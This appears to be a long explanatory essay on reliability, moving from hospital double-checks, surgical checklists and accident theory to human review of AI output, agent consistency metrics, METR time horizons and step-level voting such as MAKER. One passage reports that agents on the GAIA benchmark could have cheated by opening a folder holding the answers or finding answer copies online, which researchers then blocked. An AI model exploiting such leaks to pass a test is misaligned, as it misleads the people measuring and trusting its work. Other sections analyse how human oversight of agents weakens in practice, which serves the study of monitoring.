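Johanna Westbrook, who co-wrote the review, and her colleagues also watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for 1%, and no complete double-check for the other 231. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the other 231, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy except for timing. The comparison is weak because the second group is small, but it gives no sign that double-checking has a large benefit.

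The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. Across the hospital, this took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. These figures exclude the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested independent checks by having 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepare simulated doses in which the researchers had planted errors. The last column of the table shows how often two nurses would both miss an error if each missed errors independently at the rate for one nurse.

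| Nurses | One nurse misses | Two nurses miss | Two would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 22% | 11% |
| Five or more years' experience | 37% | 17.5% | 14% |
| Less than five years' experience | 27% | 33% | 7% |

The results imply a dependence weight of about 49% for all the nurses together, almost exactly THERP's high level, and about 17% for the experienced nurses, close to the moderate level. The less experienced nurses seemed to do worse in pairs, though that difference could easily be chance. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when going first in a pair, presumably because they relied on the second nurse. Double-checking added about five minutes to each set of drugs. The researchers concluded that hospitals might do better to train nurses to check well alone.

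Checks are often less thorough in practice than planned, so two signatures on a chart do not show that two people did the calculation. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 55% of staff noticed a drug of the wrong strength or form, and the typical participant completed one of the seven items on the double-check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped. All of them reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks.

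Even a check that works can take many hours of staff time for each error it prevents. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as in Sydney, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of nurses' time. This is only a rough illustration, because the two hospitals counted errors very differently. Spending that much time might be reasonable for a chemotherapy drug that can kill, but not for a vitamin tablet.

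The evidence for limiting double-checks to dangerous drugs is mixed, although the policy seems sensible. For doses that did not require a double-check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when the Sydney nurses chose to do one and 37 when they didn't. They may have been good at recognising when they needed help. In an Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked every drug. However, units with no double-checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, so the checks may not explain the difference. More careful units may also report more of their errors.

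### Surgical checklists

A checklist costs much less than a second nurse. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics and a count of the instruments. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

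Ontario then had nearly all its hospitals adopt surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of them, from the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and the complication rate barely changed. The results are compatible with up to about a 20% reduction in the odds of death, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one as large as in the first study.

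One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but nobody watched the operations to check. In the first study, researchers had introduced the checklist with training and the help of local leaders. Surgical teams may also need longer than three months to change how they work. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve too, because their starting death rate was half that of the first study's hospitals and they already did many of the listed steps.

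The first result may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements or the presence of observers could account for part of the fall. Their death rates were based on only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. The checklist probably helps teams that were forgetting things and use it seriously, but serious use is harder to require by law than a signed form.

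### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are both complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, since a cancelled lecture can be held a week later, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow classed nuclear plants as having both properties. He called accidents in such systems normal because they follow from the design, even though they may be rare.

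Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979. As Boring and Gertman describe it, a minor cooling fault shut down the reactor. The backup system was unavailable because staff had failed to restore it. A relief valve then stuck open, but the indicator light did not show its true position. The operators had learned to worry about too much water in the system, so they cut off water that the reactor needed. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they misled operators who were trying to follow their training. Perrow concluded that more safety devices could make such a plant more dangerous, because they add more parts that can interact.

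Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly, made several people responsible for noticing the same danger, and let whoever knew most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. They also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. On one American carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to land elsewhere while they searched for the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

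Such habits cost a lot. An aircraft carrier keeps far more people on deck than it would need if nothing ever went wrong, and an ordinary airline could not divert all its flights whenever someone lost a spanner. The research also selected organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so some of the habits may have been just as common in organisations with bad records.

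A good safety record can also lead people to relax the checks that produced it. An article by Sharon Beder, reprinted in Boring and Gertman's course, describes how this happened before the Challenger disaster. The seals on the shuttle's booster rockets showed damage after three of five flights in 1984 and eight of nine in 1985. Because the shuttle had returned safely each time, managers at NASA and its contractor began to treat the damage as acceptable. They also tested and inspected less thoroughly than they had for the early launches. NASA had identified nearly 300 hazards, and the shuttle might never have flown if any one of them could have blocked a launch.

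Scott Sagan tested both theories on the organisations that controlled America's nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a long series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, although no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident.

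Sagan later applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards can shirk because they expect others to be watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Any guard may also be a thief. Suppose outsiders attack a site with 1% probability each year, each guard independently fails to stop them 10% of the time, and each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping to steal the material. With n guards, the yearly probability of theft is roughly

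0.01 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.0001n

There are 110 thefts per 100,000 years with one guard, 30 with two and 100 with ten, because each guard after the second adds more risk than he removes. The best number of guards depends on the inputs, which are invented here, but there is a best number whenever each guard could do the damage alone. Requiring two people to open the vault together would change the result, because a thief would then need an accomplice.

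### People checking machines

A person who supervises an automatic system has to look for failures that rarely happen. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also had to search more images for each tool they found, about 143 when tools were rare compared with about two when they were common.

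Safety drivers in self-driving cars can also stop paying attention. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Several months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A second person might have helped, but after hundreds of uneventful hours both might have stopped watching.

Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to help keep staff alert and to measure how much they miss. Similarly, if a reviewer catches 140 of 200 planted errors, her miss rate is about 30%, and probably between 24% and 37%. The measurement is useful only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

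Reviewers of AI output usually see the machine's answer before forming their own, so their checks are primed, like those of the Sydney nurses. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Having radiologists record their own rating first would make the check more independent, but it would also remove most of the time saved by using AI.

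Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer who knows less than the system can still catch obvious, serious errors but will also overrule some correct answers.

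Reviewing also takes time that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and she has to do it herself whenever she rejects the AI's version. If she rejects 56% of attempts, she saves time only if instructing the AI and reviewing its work take less than 26 minutes per task. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers using tools from early that year accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer than without AI, although they had expected to be faster. Better tools should lower the rejection rate, but they also make errors rarer and easier to miss.

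People who use AI agents a lot tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%, so they were still paying attention but had switched from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. This saves a lot of time when mistakes are visible and reversible, but it offers little protection against an agent that deletes a database in a single step.

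## How reliably current AI agents repeat their successes

People who let an AI agent work without approving each step need to know whether it will succeed again at a task it has done before. Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the average share of test tasks it completes. But two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success.

### One success or all of them

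Researchers who run each task several times can report two other measures. As Rabanser and colleagues define them, pass@k requires at least one success in k runs, and pass^k requires all k runs to succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, independently, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The score for a whole benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, is the average over its tasks.

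A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent eight times and keep any version that passes, so the relevant measure for her is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds. An airline that uses an agent to issue refunds gets one run per customer, and every customer who makes the same request should get the right refund. It should therefore look at pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

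The table compares three imaginary agents that are all 90% accurate.

| How the agent succeeds | At least one of 8 runs succeeds | All 8 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every task | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | Almost 100% | 58% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

An agent with 90% accuracy has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task only if every task is equally hard. If some tasks are harder than others, the true figure is higher, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The agent in the last row is the easiest to work with, because its owner can learn which tasks to give to somebody else.

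A high pass^k doesn't help as much with a long job made up of different tasks. If the job needs eight tasks drawn at random, each of the three agents finishes it 43% of the time, by the series rule.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a real example of a mixed set of tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall accuracy would be 50%, and it would succeed in all of eight runs on about 33% of tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task instead, it would do so on 0.4%. "Always" here means in each of a handful of runs, and an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

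### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The published version covers 15 agents.

The team ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

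| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, follow a similar order and cost a similar amount |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, separates successes from failures, and does both |
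| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Princeton University's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate.

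Most agents coped well when tools failed, but rewording the instructions hurt some of them much more than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations.

Many agents were also poor at telling when they had failed. The most accurate agent on the tracker completed 80% of its tasks. In random pairs of one success and one failure, it was more confident about the success only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A company could not save much work by checking only the results this agent doubted.

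The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability had less room to rise, since even the least robust agent scored 0.84 for robustness. It is fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, while the gap between the best reliability score and a perfect one is about 40% of the gap for the worst score. Reliability still improves more slowly by this comparison, but it does rise with accuracy, and the six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate.

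### Consistent failure

The preprint's formula for consistent outcomes contained a mistake. It gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same as three. After several readers pointed this out, the team changed the score for each task to

(2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. With this formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 on average. Allowing for the small number of runs, this means that two new runs of the same task would have the same outcome about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent.

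An agent that always fails also scores 1, because p is zero. The tracker's least accurate agent completes 17% of its tasks, but its score for consistent outcomes is 0.80, the fifth highest. An agent with 50% accuracy has the lowest score. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, it becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. This could make reliability seem to lag behind accuracy, but only slightly, because consistent outcomes make up a ninth of the overall score.

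Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and deploy safely than one that fails on different tasks each time. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but a buyer who needs the work done should also look at pass^k. An agent that always fails scores zero on pass^k and has no reliability by the usual engineering definition.

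The team also found three ways agents could cheat on GAIA. A file containing the correct answer was in a folder the agents could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some websites had copies of the answers. The team removed the answers from the folder and the name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host copies. They also added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task involving one type of spreadsheet. The consistency formula would have counted those failures as perfectly consistent.

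The study has other limits. It used only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and it included only 26 customer-service tasks. The team also turned off the randomness in how models choose words where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The newest models the tracker lists as tested are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the findings may not hold for it or for later models.

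Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, accept that they could be wrong about how long the problem will last. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of the agents' failures stops mattering.

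### Longer tasks

METR measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. The length is the time a skilled person would need, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

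P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% divided by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older tasks | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
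| Claude Opus 4.5, older tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer tasks | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At most 0.19 |

The Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% figure for Mythos comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

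The 80% horizon grew about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart 13 months apart. If Mythos has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, then under METR's curve it fails about 3% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a large improvement in reliability in the engineering sense, but it is consistent with the Princeton finding because METR's curve tracks average success, which the Princeton team counts as accuracy.

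### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, and cannot recover from a failure. Its success rate then follows the exponential formula for parts with a constant failure rate, and its 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

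The model predicts the horizon for any success rate p from the 50% horizon:

T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success, the multiplier is 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was close enough to that, given the noise in the data, but the later models fit less well. Multiplying Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 0.32 gives 93 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes.

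Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate is constant by fitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which NIST also used for its fuel pump. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, between the ratios for Opus and Mythos.

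A falling failure rate may mean that agents that get past the early steps have understood the task, or that they correct some of their mistakes. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, but the rate is much higher on some tasks than on others. It fails many of the hard tasks at short lengths, so almost all its remaining successes at longer lengths are on easy ones, and the average failure rate falls.

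The human results have the same ambiguity. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but noted that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

### How uncertain the 80% horizons are

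The differences between models' ratios of 80% horizon to 50% horizon may not mean much. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value were at the bottom of that range and the 80% horizon were still 27 minutes, the ratio would be 0.25, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also tried fitting a curve of the same steepness to every model, which makes the ratio identical for all of them. This predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the usual method did.

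The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve rather than from separate measurements, so failures on very easy tasks can distort both. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

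People can also mean different things by 80% success. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that if a task took people 21 minutes and was of average difficulty for its length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do it 80% of the time. For a task picked at random, the length fell to 0.8 minutes, because some short tasks are very hard for AI. Someone who hands an agent whatever work comes up needs the second figure. In comments on the post, a METR researcher said METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR had also used that definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He attributed part of the disagreement to rough guesses of how long people would take. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time.

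Even a well-measured time horizon applies only to work like the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent uses a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear goals, and agents did worse on messier tasks.

### 99% and beyond

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and extrapolating one from the existing results gives very different answers depending on the curve assumed. The table shows these extrapolations for Claude Opus 4.5, using the 50% horizon alone for the constant failure rate and both horizons for the other curves.

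| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2 seconds |

The gap between the Weibull curve and METR's curve is larger when each is fitted to all the results instead of two points. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is then about a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. Hamilton found that the two curves fit the available data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

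METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which matches the rule of three. By the same rule, 99.9% would take about 3,000 tasks and 99.999% about 300,000. As with other software, rerunning a few tasks many times would not be enough. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible to complete, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

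METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon under Ord's original model, and about ten behind with a Weibull shape of 0.6. Estimates of the doubling time range from about four to seven months. If the trend continued and one of these curves were right, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length roughly two to six years after reaching 50%.

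## Making AI systems reliable with small steps, votes and checks

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will almost certainly fail a task with a million steps. Developers can build a more reliable system without waiting for a better model by combining several calls to the same one, much as von Neumann combined unreliable gates. In a 2016 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this aim "reliability amplification". He hoped to make AI systems more capable by combining many decisions from weaker ones, but more decisions also mean more chances to fail. Designers therefore have to make each decision more reliable too, for example by taking a majority vote among several copies of the weaker system.

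With language models, the simplest form of this is self-consistency voting. A program asks a model the same question several times, lets it reason afresh each time, and takes the most common final answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, report that this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points in an early test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Voting helps with slips in reasoning, which vary between samples, but not with missing knowledge, which tends to produce the same wrong answer every time.

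### One move per call

Voting on whole answers fails on long tasks because two long answers rarely match. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) voted on every step instead. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed with more.

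In the MAKER system, each call to the model makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. The reply gives the next move and the resulting position, and a program passes both to the next call. The program throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again. It keeps sampling replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.

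MAKER counts votes with an ordinary program that practically never miscounts, so it avoids von Neumann's problem of vote counters that err as often as the parts they check. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares the design to an error-correcting code, although the two are similar only in structure.

### How many votes a long task needs

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins with w votes against it, there are k + w right votes and w wrong ones, and that sequence has probability pᵏ⁺ʷ(1 − p)ʷ. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁺ʷpʷ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The same ratio therefore holds for all the sequences together, which gives

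P(step succeeds) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Under the series rule, the probability of getting all s steps of a task right is this value raised to the power s. The table shows the results for a million steps at p = 0.999.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that every step is right | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first reply wins) | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
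| 4 | 99.9999% | 4.0 |

Going from one call per step to three turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times longer needs only one more. In general, to finish the whole task with probability t (close to 1), the lead has to be about

k ≈ ln(s / (1 − t)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

The right answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, and a task of s steps takes s times as many. Since k grows with ln s, the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

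The cost depends much more on p. To have a 90% chance of getting a million steps right, the system needs:

| Chance that one reply is right | Lead required | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

At 50% or below, no lead is large enough if all the wrong replies agree.

Larger steps quickly become too expensive. If a model makes m moves in one call, two replies match only if all m moves match. When each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, a reply with 1,000 moves is entirely right 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 moves only once in 22,000. Wrong replies rarely match each other either, so most votes are wasted. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of collecting useful votes rises as 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a move is right. Their formula favors large steps by assuming that a model makes no more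 errors per move in a long reply than in a short one. But it leaves out the cost of repeating the instructions in every call, so a few moves per call might be cheaper than one.

### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake. A 95% chance of success required a lead of three votes.

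MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In some replies, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for its top disk and moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. These replies gave the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. When the team drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead grew.

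Discarding suspicious replies also helped. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when a program tried to repair badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies instead eliminated some of the extra cases.

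### Conditions that the puzzle satisfied

Cognizant's own summary of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), says that MAKER executes a known plan. The prompt told the model exactly how to choose each move, and Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could solve the puzzle. They also tested a version in which agents decided for themselves, by voting, how to split up multiplication problems. It solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. That is a step towards planning, but the problems still had a single exact answer.

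A list of disks also contains all the information needed for the next call. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that handoffs between steps have to be about as reliable as the votes. If one handoff in 100,000 loses something essential, a million-step task succeeds less than 0.005% of the time, however good the voting is. A half-finished legal case or software project would be hard to summarise that reliably.

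Pai and Xian (2026) give a smaller example in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had one copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b direct the 196 dependent calls needed to compute MD5, a standard code for identifying a file or message. When other copies did the arithmetic, taking the majority of three answers corrected most of their errors. The remaining failures came mostly from the directing copy, which had to carry four long numbers from call to call without a vote to check its work. Even when exact software did the arithmetic, only 21 of 34 completed runs with the better provider were right, and another 71 never produced a result.

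### When the wrong answer is likelier

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at one step in 10,000, voting leaves about 100 errors in a million-step task. Requiring a bigger lead in votes makes those errors more certain.

The right answer can win a vote without a majority, however. In an example from *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), each reply is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time and blank otherwise. If all the wrong replies agree, a vote among 16 replies picks the right answer 7.4% of the time. If they are spread evenly over 32 different answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the most common wrong answer. According to a theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), the number that guarantees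 a given reliability grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap quadruples the votes.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that in another simple puzzle, the model's most likely answer was wrong at some steps. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. The researchers supplied the strategy, used one call per move, and required a three-vote lead to accept a move. They also tried lookahead. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system voted on what those plans implied for the disputed move.

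| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The same voting scheme that completed a million moves of one puzzle failed on another that needed fewer than 200. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out or added a checker when copying a long row of one colour. As the puzzle grew, GPT-5.2's results with voting went from 0% to 96% and back to 0%, because they depended on whether the model got a particular position wrong. Different models had trouble with different positions, so a mixture of models might do better.

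With o4-mini and 13 checkers per colour, lookahead used 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for single calls. It also relied on disagreement between votes to identify hard moves. On the largest puzzle, GPT-5.2's votes were often unanimous and wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes per move from 17 to 70. Token use rose to 43.5 million for a puzzle of 323 moves.

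### Voting on less tidy tasks

An AI agent using the web may have several good next actions to choose from, and many ways of describing each. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b propose several actions at each step, used another model to group those that meant the same thing, and carried out the most popular one.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
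|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, the agent solved 4.4 more tasks per 100 with ten proposals than with one. That works out to about 19 million tokens per extra success, compared with about 250,000 per success for a single-proposal agent. On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks take more steps, voting made the agent worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that equivalent actions still split the vote. They ran that benchmark only once and had a model judge the results, so the figures are less certain.

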